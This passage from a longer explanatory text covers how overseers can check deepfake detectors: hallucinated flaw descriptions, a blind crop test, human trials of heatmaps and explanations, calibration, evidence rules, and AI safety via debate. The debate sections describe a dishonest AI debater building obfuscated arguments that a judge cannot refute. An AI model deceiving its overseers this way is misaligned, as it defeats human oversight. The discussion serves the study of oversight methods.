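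A third model, LEGION, marked and described a flaw in every image, including the real ones, so the presence of a mark has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that an image was generated. Its developers had trained it only on generated images, so it had no examples of pictures with nothing to mark. In generated images, about 29% of the marked area lay inside flaws that people had outlined, so the marks weren't random. But its descriptions sometimes mentioned hands that weren't in the picture, or called readable text distorted.

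All of these models date from 2024 or 2025. *Look Before You Judge* (Chen, Ta and colleagues, September 2026) gives results for somewhat newer models on TriDF, a set of deepfakes with annotated flaws. TriDF's hallucination rate measures claims about flaws that the annotations don't support, and its worst possible value is 1.

| Model | Accuracy of verdict | Share of annotated flaws mentioned | Hallucination rate |
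|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.7% | 27.1% | 0.965 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.1% | 42.1% | 0.933 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.4% | 39.9% | 0.998 |

These models often described flaws that the annotators had not recorded. Some of those flaws may have been real, since annotators miss things, but the models also did not mention most of the flaws that the annotators did record. Newer models have replaced all three, and an overseer who wants to use one should test it on pictures with known flaws before relying on its descriptions.

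### Tying reasons to regions

Several groups have tried to fix this by making the model examine particular regions before it gives a verdict. The method in *Look Before You Judge* does this without retraining the model. It first has the model write an answer about the picture. It then gives the model the same answer with a blurred copy of the picture, so that only the image differs. For each small part $v$ of the picture, it calculates

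$$\Delta(v) = \max\big(0,\; A_{\text{sharp}}(v) - A_{\text{blurred}}(v)\big),$$

where $A(v)$ is the average attention from the words of the answer to that part. A large value means that the attention depended on fine detail, which is where many editing flaws are. The method groups neighbouring parts with large values into a few regions and has the model describe each one separately, without giving a verdict. Finally, the model judges the whole picture, using the descriptions that pass a filter as tentative clues.

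On TriDF, this reduced the hallucination rate for all five models tested, but by very different amounts. InternVL-3.5-8B's rate fell from 1.00 to 0.79, and its accuracy rose from 41.8% to 54.6%. Qwen3.5-9B's rate fell only from 0.99 to 0.96, and its accuracy stayed at 69.7%. Two of the five models also mentioned fewer of the annotated flaws, so part of the improvement may come from making fewer claims.

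Simply instructing a model to give its evidence before its verdict can improve its verdicts without making the evidence real. When Chen and colleagues did this with InternVL-3.5-8B, accuracy rose to 51.1%, but the hallucination rate was still 0.99.

The hallucination rate measures agreement with annotations, so even a perfect score would not show that the model used the flaws it described. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, describing their regions as a way of proposing evidence, not as an account of what caused the verdict. The same limit applies to *GRIDEX*, whose cited regions show where synthetic speech differs from the genuine version, not what a detector used.

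Most other evaluations also measure agreement or plausibility. Li and colleagues compared their detector's reasons with reference texts and had ten experts rate the reasons for factual correctness and usefulness. The reasons for images averaged 4.39 out of 5. Hopf and colleagues asked three computer vision experts whether the flaws named in 20 explanations, half of them written by people, were in the pictures. Their detector's explanations averaged 3.57 out of 5 and the human ones 3.83.

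Hopf and colleagues also tested faithfulness with a version of the removal tests used for heatmaps. They covered the regions named in each explanation, then instead covered similar regions of the same face, such as the matching spot on the other side. They measured error as the probability the detector gave to the wrong answer. On average, the error was 45% larger when they covered the named regions than when they covered the similar ones.

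This suggests that the explanations point to regions that matter to the detector, but the effect may be small. An increase of 45% could mean that the error was 2.9% instead of 2%, which would not change any verdict. The test used only 50 images, all of which the detector had classified correctly, and the researchers don't report a margin of error. The test also doesn't show whether the detector responded to the flaw named in the explanation or to something else in the same region.

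### A blind crop test

An overseer can find out whether a box contains visible evidence without knowing how the detector works. She crops the picture to the box and gives the crop to a judge, either a person or a model, who hasn't seen the rest of the file, the verdict or the written reason. For comparison, the judge also gets a random crop of the same size from the same file and a matched crop from an authentic file, showing the same kind of object at a similar size, resolution and compression.

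Crops from authentic photographs have to be selected the same way as the disputed crop, as with the highest-scoring patches earlier. If the detector cited a hand, the overseer should have the detector pick the most suspicious hand in each authentic photograph and use those crops.

The judge sees the crops one at a time in random order and answers the same question about each, such as whether it shows a flaw that suggests generation or editing. If possible, no judge should see two crops from the same file. The overseer should also mix in some crops with obvious flaws. If a judge misses those, finding no flaws in the other crops is little evidence that they have none. The results from X-AIGD suggest that many language models would miss even the obvious flaws unless they are in the lettering.

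Here is an example with invented numbers. An overseer wants to know whether two of a detector's reasons, "merged fingers" and "smooth skin", are useful. For each reason, she collects 60 generated pictures for which the detector cited it and prepares three crops of each picture.

| Crop | Merged fingers: judge reports a flaw | Smooth skin: judge reports a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Cited by the detector | 33 of 60 | 40 of 60 |
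| Random, from the same file | 12 of 60 | 14 of 60 |
| Matched, from an authentic file | 15 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

Each cited crop has its own matched crop, so she can compare them in pairs. For merged fingers, suppose the judge reported a flaw in both crops of 9 pairs and in neither crop of 21. These 30 pairs don't favour either side. In the other 30 pairs, the judge reported a flaw only in the cited crop 24 times and only in the authentic crop 6 times. If the two kinds of crop were equally suspicious, each of these 30 pairs would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of a split at least this favourable to the cited crops would be

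$$\sum_{k=24}^{30} \binom{30}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{30} \approx 0.0007.$$

Chance is therefore a poor explanation, and the merged fingers pass the test. For smooth skin, suppose the judge reported a flaw only in the cited crop in 13 pairs and only in the authentic crop in 11. Chance alone would favor the cited crop in 13 or more of those 24 pairs about 42% of the time, so smooth skin fails the test.

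The authentic crops are needed to test smooth skin as a sign of AI generation, because a random crop may show a wall or a sleeve, while a judge who finds smooth skin suspicious will report it wherever there is a face. The judge reported a flaw in 40 cited crops and only 14 random ones, so without the authentic crops, smooth skin would have seemed to pass easily. The random crops test whether the position of the box matters. If the judge reports flaws equally often in cited and random crops, but less often in authentic ones, then the visible evidence is redundant and the detector could have drawn the box almost anywhere.

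Evidence can pass the test and still be weak. In the example, the judge reported a flaw in 33 of 60 cited crops and 15 of 60 authentic ones, a likelihood ratio of only 2.2. With thousands of pictures, even a ratio of 1.1 could be statistically significant. The overseer should therefore use the significance test to decide whether the crops contain any evidence, and the likelihood ratio to decide how much to change her mind.

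She can adapt the test to a single disputed picture by making a line-up. She puts the cited crop among 19 matched crops from authentic files and asks the judge to choose the most suspicious. If the disputed picture is authentic and the matching is good, the judge will choose its crop only one time in 20. An innocent oddity in the crop could mislead every judge, so if she asks ten judges, she can't multiply their one-in-20 chances together. Adding more authentic crops is a better way to strengthen the test.

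The written reason needs its own test, because a crop can contain a real flaw that the text describes wrongly. The overseer can show the judge a cited crop with two sentences, one the detector wrote about that crop and one it wrote about a similar object in another picture, and ask which sentence fits. If the judge chooses correctly for 39 of 60 crops, the probability of doing at least that well by guessing is about 1.4%. A sentence like FakeVLM's remark about "inconsistencies" would fit either crop, so the judge could only guess.

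An overseer without the file can have someone else run these tests and then check the arithmetic herself. She should ask how many pairs had each result, what question the judge was given, and how the tester chose the authentic crops.

### What passing and failing show

If a cited crop passes, the box contains something that people or models can recognise and that is less common in similar authentic pictures. Like the six fingers in the earlier example, this is evidence about the picture. Showing that the explanation is faithful would still require a removal or repair test on the detector.

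If the crop fails the test, the overseer should disregard the reason, but the verdict may still be right. When the evidence is spread as thinly as in the earlier example of 10,000 patches, no box could pass, not even one drawn by an honest detector.

Some training methods teach a detector when not to draw a box. Li and colleagues reward their detector for drawing accurate boxes on partly edited pictures and for drawing none on fully synthetic ones. A detector trained this way can report that a picture is synthetic without inventing a location for the evidence. An overseer who insists on a box for every verdict would be asking for the kind of reason that fails the crop test.

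## What people gain from being shown heatmaps and regions

A faithful heatmap, or a box around a flaw that passes the crop test, may still not help the person who sees it. Researchers test whether it helps by comparing people's decisions with and without the explanation. Some of the verdicts in the comparison must be wrong, because otherwise an explanation that makes people accept every verdict will look useful.

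### Verdicts, heatmaps and both together

*The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,560 people to decide whether pictures of faces were real or generated. For the main comparison, 1,260 of them judged 18 faces alone, then 18 new ones with a detector's verdict, its heatmap or both. Each set of 18 had 6 real faces and 12 from six generators. Participants also marked the areas that had led them to each answer, and nobody told them whether they were right.

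| Help from the detector | Average accuracy | p-value, compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 56% | |
| Heatmap only | about 56% | 0.315 |
| Verdict and heatmap | about 56% | 0.369 |
| Verdict only | 59% to 61% | 0.011 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the help made no difference. Only the verdict on its own gave a gain that chance would rarely produce. The 59% is for an ordinary detector and the 61% for one trained to focus on areas that people had marked as important. The second detector's heatmaps were closer to the areas participants marked, but they didn't help either. People concentrated on the eyes, nose and mouth whether their answers were right or wrong, so a heatmap that highlights those features may show them nothing new.

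Participants generally agreed with the detector more often when they saw its heatmap along with its verdict. Boyd and colleagues suggest that the heatmap made people more confident in a detector that was often wrong. That would explain why participants were less accurate with both than with the verdict alone, but the p-values are for comparisons between each kind of help and no help, so they don't show whether that difference is statistically significant.

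The experiment has serious limits. The ordinary detector was right about 50% of the time and the other about 60%, so nobody saw a heatmap from an accurate detector. Each heatmap was an animation that cycled through the maps of ten models in ten seconds. The six generators are older than the ones that produce most fakes today. Because two thirds of the faces were generated, someone who answered "generated" every time would have scored 67%, more than any group averaged.

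The other 300 participants saw verdicts without heatmaps. For some of them, the researchers replaced the detector's verdicts, without telling them, with prepared labels that were right either 90% or 10% of the time. People scored 63.2% with the good labels and 56.6% with the bad ones. They evidently noticed the difference, but they could have scored 90% by always following the good labels or always reversing the bad ones.

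Boyd and colleagues conclude that people do better when they know the detector's accuracy, but their figures support this only weakly. With the 90% labels, people averaged 65.2% when told the true accuracy and 62.4% when told it was 60%. With 50 people in each group, that gap is about 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. With the 60% detector, people who knew its accuracy did slightly worse than those who didn't (59.6% against 60.4%).

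Asking people which heatmaps they like is a poor substitute for measuring whether heatmaps improve their decisions. In *Quantitative Metrics for Evaluating Explanations of Video DeepFake Detectors*, Baldassarre, Debard and colleagues (2022) had 34 people rate four ways of drawing a heatmap on ten deepfake videos, which use AI to alter a person's face. Participants preferred the style that coloured whole features, such as the mouth, instead of scattered pixels. Every video was fake and participants didn't judge whether the videos were real, so the ratings can't show whether the preferred style would help people tell real videos from fake ones.

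### Exaggerating the flaw

A detector can also change the video so that the flaw is easier to see. Fosco, Josephs and colleagues (2022), in *Deepfake Caricatures*, first had people paint over the parts of deepfake videos that looked unnatural. They trained a network to predict these areas in new videos. A second network turns each frame into a code, exaggerates the change from one frame to the next in the predicted areas, and turns the result back into a picture. In simplified form, the new code for frame $i+1$ is

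$$\hat{e}_{i+1} = e_i + \alpha\,(e_{i+1} - e_i)\odot A,$$

where $e_i$ is the code for frame $i$, $A$ is the map of predicted flaws, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect and $\odot$ multiplies the two place by place. A slight tremor at the edge of a mouth becomes a visible ripple across the face.

In a test with 50 difficult deepfakes and 50 real videos, people without help recognised 53% of the fakes. People who saw a text label on the fakes recognised 78%, and people who saw the exaggerated versions of the fakes recognised 94%. Each group had 30 people.

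*Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility* (Josephs, Fosco and Oliva, 2024) repeated the comparison with about 180 people per group, under conditions closer to ordinary browsing.

| Viewing condition | Share of plain fakes recognised | Share of exaggerated fakes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit, half the videos fake | 73.3% | 95.1% |
| Only one video in five fake | 54.8% | 94.9% |
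| Two seconds per video | 65.3% | 94.4% |
| Counting digits at the same time | 67.4% | 92.6% |
| Heavily compressed video | 65.5% | 93.2% |

These gains are far larger than any in Boyd's experiment. A heatmap only shows viewers where to look, and they may see nothing unusual there. Exaggerating the flaw makes it easier to perceive.

But the researchers exaggerated only the fakes and left every real video unchanged, so participants could also identify a fake just by seeing a rippling face. A red dot on every fake might have worked nearly as well once people knew what it meant. Participants in the larger experiment could quickly learn what the rippling meant, because the researchers told them after each video whether they had been right.

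A further experiment by Josephs and colleagues, with 298 people, gave no such feedback. Participants rated a video, saw either a text verdict or the output of the exaggerating system, and could then change their rating. The output was always correct. Even so, in an analysis limited to fake videos, final accuracy with exaggeration was only 64.4%. Exaggeration did better than text on medium and difficult fakes but no better on easy ones. It led people to change their ratings more often, but not by larger amounts. People who were confident in their first answers were less likely to change them, even after allowing for how accurate those answers were.

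None of these experiments shows what happens when the system is wrong. If it mistakenly exaggerates 10 of 100 genuine videos, and people call 95% of rippling faces fake, they will reject nine or ten genuine videos as a result. Testing this would mean putting real videos through the same process. People who follow the signal will reject real and fake rippling faces equally often, while people who check the flaw should accept more of the real ones.

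### Traces with no visible form

Fosco and colleagues trained their system on flaws that people had already seen. Many of the traces in earlier sections can't be seen or heard, and making them stronger doesn't necessarily help. Amplifying a recording that contains the faint ripple left by upsampling would amplify the surrounding noise equally, so the ripple would be just as hard to hear.

The spectrum of a long enough stretch of sound can show the ripple as a peak that anyone can see on a plot, but the peak doesn't correspond to any one moment in the recording.

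This works for a spectral peak because the analyst knows what to measure. When a neural network adds up thousands of unnamed traces, she can plot only its score. Software could still produce a convincing image. Josephs and colleagues propose adding distortions to videos that other methods, such as metadata checks, have identified as fake. The distortions might be an effective warning, but they aren't in the original file, and viewers could easily mistake them for evidence. An overseer who receives an enhanced picture should therefore ask for the original, and for authentic files enhanced in the same way.

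### Explanations of answers people cannot check

Written reasons raise the same difficulty. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested them in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. In this respect they resemble an overseer who has a file but can't perceive the trace.

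Each participant judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer, and each of the others also saw one kind of explanation: the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer that another model wrote afterwards, or arguments for and against it. False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

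| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments both for and against an answer improve their judgment. Their table supports this less clearly. False trust was highest when people saw no explanation. Seeing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points without raising acceptance of wrong ones, so it also seems to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The conclusion better fits the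 results for the argument in favor of the answer, which raised acceptance of both.

All of these differences are uncertain. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments, which gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points, or more if judgments by the same person are correlated. The drop in the acceptance rate for wrong answers, from 54.2% to 46.9%, could be due to chance. Even in the best groups, acceptance was weak evidence that an answer was right, since people were only about 1.4 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one.

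The participants' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how useful they were. They rated the argument for the answer as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, although a different model had written it afterwards. They rated the actual reasoning as helpful 56.5% of the time. People who found the full reasoning helpful accepted 86.7% of the answers and were right 55.8% of the time, while those who found it unhelpful accepted 35.6% and were right 66.7% of the time. These figures don't prove that helpful-looking reasoning causes mistakes, because being persuaded may itself lead people to call an explanation helpful.

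### Photographs offered as evidence

*Can You Trust What You See?* reports a test with newer generators than Boyd's and with photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as pictures of dented cars and spoiled food. The researchers paired 200 real photographs with 1,200 imitations from six recent generators. Without AI help, 136 people each judged 10 real and 10 generated pictures and were right 64.8% of the time. They recognised only 48.5% and 51.0% of the pictures from the two strongest generators as generated.

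Looking longer didn't seem to help. The fastest fifth of answers (median 12 seconds) were right 72.0% of the time, and the slowest fifth (about two minutes) were right 60.6% of the time. People probably took longer on hard pictures, so this doesn't show that careful inspection makes answers less accurate. The website prevented people from zooming in, which would have made small flaws hard to check. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy than time, since people who said they were completely certain were right 82% of the time.

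Four multimodal language models judged the same pictures and made very different mistakes. None called any of the 200 real photographs generated, but they recognised only 32% to 58% of the generated ones, with Gemini 3 Flash doing best. Because Gemini raised no false alarms, its true false-positive rate is probably below 1.5%, so its verdict of "generated" has a likelihood ratio of at least about 39. Its verdict of "real" favours authenticity by only 2.4 to 1, and by less than 1.2 to 1 if the alternative is an image from the generator that is hardest to detect.

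An overseer should therefore take such a model's answer of "generated" seriously on pictures like these, but give "real" little weight. The participants never saw the models' answers, so the test doesn't show whether people would weigh the two answers differently. An experiment with labels suggests they might not. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026), 1,354 people judged news posts, some with labels marking the images as AI-generated. The labels reduced belief in false claims that came with generated images. But they made people more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims that came with labelled images. People apparently used a label about how the image was made to judge whether the claim was true.

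### Whether the explanation lets a person check the answer

The computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that an explanation helps people make decisions only if it lets them verify the answer. Boyd's result fits this well. The heatmaps didn't help, and a bright patch over a cheek gives a viewer no way to confirm that the face is generated. The verdict alone did help, but viewers could have benefited from accepting it without checking anything, if it was right more often than they were.

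The deepfake video results are harder to interpret because exaggeration may have let people verify a flaw or only made the verdict more noticeable, and the experiments can't separate the two. Palod's results would count against a strict version of the argument if the gains are real, because few participants could verify the answers. Participants may still have caught a mistake in one step of the reasoning or seen that the case against an answer was stronger, so the argument is more convincing if verification comes in degrees.

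Palod and colleagues add that people who can check an answer themselves don't need the explanation. Among people who said they knew the solution to a problem, those who saw only the model's answer judged it correctly 80% of the time. Explanations should therefore be most useful for flaws that people would miss alone but can confirm once someone points them out. The shadow that fits no single light source is a good candidate. A viewer may not notice it, but she can follow the lines once an analyst has drawn them. If the evidence is thousands of imperceptible traces, she can't confirm them even when someone points to some of them.

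## Checking a verdict when no region can prove it

An overseer who can't confirm the traces in a file can still find out how often the detector has been right about similar files. People trust pregnancy tests on the same basis, without checking the chemistry.

### Testing on matched cases

To test the detector, the person checking the verdict needs files of known origin that match the disputed one in format, compression, subject and date. Suppose the dispute is about a photograph of a dented car that arrived through WhatsApp as a JPEG. The authentic test files should be everyday photographs of damaged cars sent through WhatsApp. The generated ones should come from generators that were available when the disputed picture appeared, and should also be sent through WhatsApp. The checker should set the detector's threshold before the test starts.

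A test that matches only some of these conditions can be badly misleading. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, the detector DNF recognised 90.6% of generated images in their original form and 91.0% after sharing, but only 0.05% after scanning or re-photographing. If the disputed file is a photograph of a screen, DNF's good results on shared images don't show that it would work on that file.

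The date matters because detectors often miss the output of newer generators. *Can You Trust What You See?* tested three specialised detectors, at a threshold of 0.5, on 1,200 images from six recent generators. UnivFD, from 2023, recognised none of the images as generated. CNNDetect, from 2020, recognised 1.2%, and the third detector recognised 9.2%.

An average over generators can also hide failures. On average, the four multimodal language models in the same study recognised 97.6% of the images from Qwen-Image-Plus but only 5.9% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. The human participants' error rate varied with the subject of the image. They wrongly rejected 51.3% of real receipts but 27.5% of real photographs of product defects. They often cited creases and warping, which are normal in receipts.

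Showing that false positives are rare takes many authentic files. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of authentic files, the probability that it flags none of $n$ independent ones is $0.99^n$. This first drops below 5% at $n = 299$:

$$0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495.$$

If the detector flags none of 299 authentic files, the overseer can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below 1%. If it flags one, she needs 473 files in total to reach the same conclusion. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, she needs 2,995 files without a false alarm. The files should also come from many sources, since 299 photographs from one phone mostly test the detector on that phone's photographs.

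### Turning a score into a probability

When a detector gives a picture a score of 0.95, the probability that the picture is generated may be far from 95%. To calibrate the score, the overseer counts how often scores in the same range occur among matched authentic and generated files. This table uses invented results for 1,000 files of each kind.

| Detector's score | Authentic files | Generated files | Likelihood ratio for "generated" |
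|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 850 | 120 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 95 | 190 | 2 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 50 | 250 | 5 |
| Above 0.99 | 5 | 440 | 88 |

A score of 0.95 therefore has a likelihood ratio of 5. If 1% of the pictures in the overseer's queue are generated, a picture with that score has only about a 5% chance of being generated. The ratio of 88 is uncertain because it depends on just five authentic files, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 38 to 270.

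With enough files, an analyst can fit a smooth curve, often by logistic regression, instead of using bands, and should then check it on new files. If the curve is well calibrated, ratios near 5 will be about five times as common among the generated files as among the authentic ones.

A language model's stated confidence also needs calibration. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, GPT-5.1's answers were right 65% of the time at confidence level 5 out of 7, but only 29% of the time at level 7. Six of every seven pictures in the test were generated, and all of the model's mistakes were generated pictures that it called real, so its accuracy would be higher in a queue of mostly authentic pictures. The answers were still informative. When the researchers combined each answer and its confidence into one score, GPT-5.1 ranked a random generated picture as more suspicious than a random real one 75%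 of the time, compared with 69% for people.

As in the earlier example of 10,000 photographs, the base rate (the share of fakes among the files being checked) matters even for a good detector. If 1% of the files are fake, and a detector catches 90% of fakes but wrongly flags 1% of authentic files, only about 48% of the files it flags are fake. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 90% of the flagged files would be fake. A test on 299 authentic files with no false alarms could easily leave the overseer unsure which of these two false-positive rates is closer to her detector's.

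She can estimate the base rate from the share of the queue that the detector flags, $q$. If $d$ is the share of fakes it catches and $f$ is its false-positive rate, the share of fakes is

$$\pi = \frac{q-f}{d-f}.$$

If the detector flags 1.89% of the queue, the rates above give an estimated base rate of 1%. But if the true false-positive rate is 0.5%, the estimate rises to about 1.6%. When fakes are rare, a small error in the false-positive rate causes a large error in the estimate.

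### Whether a second detector adds anything

A second detector helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two detectors each catch 90% of fakes and wrongly flag 2% of authentic files. If their errors were independent, a flag from both would have a likelihood ratio of $0.81/0.0004$, or 2,025. But if a test on matched files showed that 85% of the fakes and 1.2% of the authentic files were flagged by both detectors, the ratio for a double flag would be only 71, compared with 45 for a single flag.

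The four language models in *Can You Trust What You See?* often made the same mistakes. All four missed the same 38.8% of the generated images, compared with about 9.9% if their errors had been independent. Since none of them flagged any of the 200 authentic photographs, a verdict of "real" from all four favours authenticity by about 2.6 to 1. The same verdict from Gemini 3 Flash alone favours it by 2.4 to 1, so asking the other three adds almost no evidence.

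Much of this overlap arises because some generators' images are harder to detect than others'. Even if the models' errors had been independent for images from the same generator, all four would have missed about 29% of the images. An overseer should therefore compare detectors on images from the generators she considers most likely, as well as on the whole collection. She should also compare their false alarms. This study can't show whether the models' false alarms coincide, because there were none.

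A different kind of judge, such as a person, may add more than another similar model. Correctness on the same images had a correlation of 0.66 to 0.84 between two models, but 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. Each image had only about 2.6 human judgments, and that noise would lower the human figures even if people and models found the same images difficult. Still, most people were right and most models were wrong on 18.8% of the images. The reverse was true on 10.4%, and both groups were wrong on 15.2%.

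Detectors from different developers can also share a component, as the three speech detectors built on WavLM do. If compression disrupts that component, they may all fail.

### Hiding known cases in the queue

A detector that passes a test in January may miss images from a generator released in March. The overseer can notice this by continuing to add files of known origin to the ordinary queue. The detector's operator shouldn't be told which files these are, because they could give them extra attention. The files also need ordinary names, metadata and arrival times so that nobody can pick them out.

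Suppose she adds 20 generated files a week to test a detector that normally catches 90% of such files, and investigates whenever it misses six or more. Chance alone would trigger an investigation in about 1% of weeks. If the detector's catch rate fell to 50%, she would have about a 98% chance of noticing in the first week. A fall to 80% would trigger an investigation in only about 20% of weeks.

False positives are rarer, so measuring them takes longer. With 20 authentic files a week, she needs 15 weeks to reach 299. She also can't use hidden files to test for weakness against a generator she doesn't have, so a good record on those files may not apply to a forger who uses a private model.

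### What laboratories and courts ask for

In its 2015 guideline on evaluative reporting, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes asks experts to consider how probable their findings are under at least two competing hypotheses, and to report the strength of the evidence as a likelihood ratio. The court then combines that ratio with the other evidence. The guideline is not law. A laboratory can follow it only if it has suitable test data for the detector.

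In the United States, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert testimony to be reliable, including testimony that relies on an AI system's output. The standard is less clear when a party offers the output without an expert, perhaps through an employee who ran the program but doesn't know how it works. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, by the committee's chair, Furman (2026), includes among the committee's examples a program that compares two works of art for similarity.

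Rule 707 is not in force. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 to publish it for comment in May 2025, with the Department of Justice dissenting. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) records more than 70 written comments. Some critics thought the rule was too broad because it might cover routine evidence such as location data. Others worried that poorer litigants couldn't afford the experts it would require.

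In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but recommended no action on it. In June the committee above it sent the rule back for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project.

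The revised draft would require the party offering the output to show that the method is reliable and that someone applied it reliably to the facts of the case. A detector's general test results would help show the first, but showing the second would take something closer to a matched test. The party would also have to give the other side notice and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, though the court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Furman reports that some commenters had argued that unbiased validation tests should be enough. That argument has some force for detectors whose workings even an expert can't explain.

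Rule 707 covers only output that a party admits came from AI, so it would presumably apply to a detector's verdict that a photograph is fake, but not to the suspected deepfake itself. For disputed recordings and images, the committee is considering an amendment to Rule 901, on authentication. It heard experts on both proposals on 15 October 2026, and Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) describes the committee as apparently split. Only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had reported a deepfake challenge. Such disputes may still be rare, but the count excludes any fakes that went unnoticed.

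A committee in Ontario, Canada, is drafting civil rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the text was due in November 2026.

### Auditing a table of scores without the file

An overseer without the file can use all of these checks if someone she trusts runs the tests and gives her the counts. If she also receives the detector's working, such as the table of 10,000 patch scores in the earlier example of thin evidence, she needs to check separately whether the table and its total are accurate and whether such scores indicate that a picture is generated.

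Anyone can redo the addition, but checking the entries takes someone with the file. Suppose an authentic image has a total log-likelihood ratio of −12.5, and a dishonest reporter wants to raise it to +12.5. If he changes the values of selected patches to 0.2 each, he needs about 125 false entries. A trusted person then recomputes 300 patches chosen at random. The probability that she finds at least one false entry is about

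$$1-(1-0.0125)^{300} \approx 0.98.$$

A reporter who only wants the total to end up just above zero needs about 63 false entries, and the same audit would catch him about 85% of the time. Checking about 600 patches would bring that back up to 98%. The overseer should choose the patches only after she has received the whole table, because otherwise the reporter could falsify the ones she won't check.

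She might notice these particular lies even without an audit. A value of 0.2 corresponds to a patch score of about 4, and a true table of 10,000 scores would usually contain none that high.

Small errors in every entry are harder to notice. If the reporter rounds each score up to the next tenth, he adds 0.05 on average, which equals the difference between authentic and generated images in the example. An auditor who ignored discrepancies smaller than 0.1 would approve every patch. She should also average the discrepancies, because honest rounding errors go in both directions and mostly cancel.

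A perfect audit of the table can't show that the scores mean what the reporter claims. If one phone's software raises every patch score by 0.05, an authentic photograph from that phone will get the same total as a typical generated image. Every recomputed patch will match the table, but the verdict will be wrong. Only tests on other files can reveal this error. A trusted third party could give the detector authentic photographs from that phone, mixed with generated images, and record the correct labels. The overseer can then compare the labels with the verdicts without seeing the pictures.

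### Debating a sum of small traces

She could also have two AI systems argue about the verdict. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems this way. Two systems take turns making short statements, and a person then judges which gave the most true and useful information. In later versions, the debaters repeatedly divide a claim into smaller ones, pursuing only one each time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this is necessary because an argument simple enough for a person to check at every step may be too long even for the AI to write out.

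For example, two debaters might disagree about whether a large program works. They could narrow the disagreement to one function, then to one line that uses a library, and finally to which version of the library is installed. The judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the program.

This approach can settle a dispute about the patch table. The debater who claims a total of +12.5 must state how much each half of the image contributes. If his total is false, at least one of those two figures is false, and his opponent picks a half with a false figure. After at most 14 rounds of halving, they disagree about a single patch, which a trusted person can recompute. The opponent needs the file to calculate the true sums. The recomputation must also be precise, because if the error is spread evenly over all 10,000 patches, the debaters will disagree about the last score by only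 0.05.

The halving doesn't help if the debaters agree on every score but disagree about whether the scores indicate generation. They could still narrow the discussion to one patch, but most patches change the odds by only about 5% or less. The verdict combines many of these small changes, so being right about one patch wouldn't settle it.

### The obfuscated-arguments problem

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found a related problem when they tested debate with people in both roles. A dishonest debater could often construct a long argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could find the mistake.

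Their simplest illustration uses a very large number known not to be prime. The dishonest debater argues that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some value $X$ and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing something about the number's factors, which are extremely hard to find. She can only reply that there is a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument, and the judge may be unable to tell the two situations apart.

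Barnes and Christiano saw similar difficulties in debates about physics problems. Two honest arguments had about 30 steps each with less than half written out. At the end points reached, the largest disagreement was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a step to favour the honest side, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

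They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a single mistake, or robust enough that it fails only when it contains many mistakes. By this standard, adding up many weak pieces of evidence is fairly safe, since falsifying the total takes either many false entries or a consistent error that an audit can find. But the inference from the scores is not robust, because it depends on an assumption about how authentic files score, and an error in that assumption affects every patch.

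### Prover-estimator debate and thin evidence

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to reduce the problem by no longer requiring the second debater to find the mistake. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. The prover is rewarded for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, with larger rewards for larger errors.

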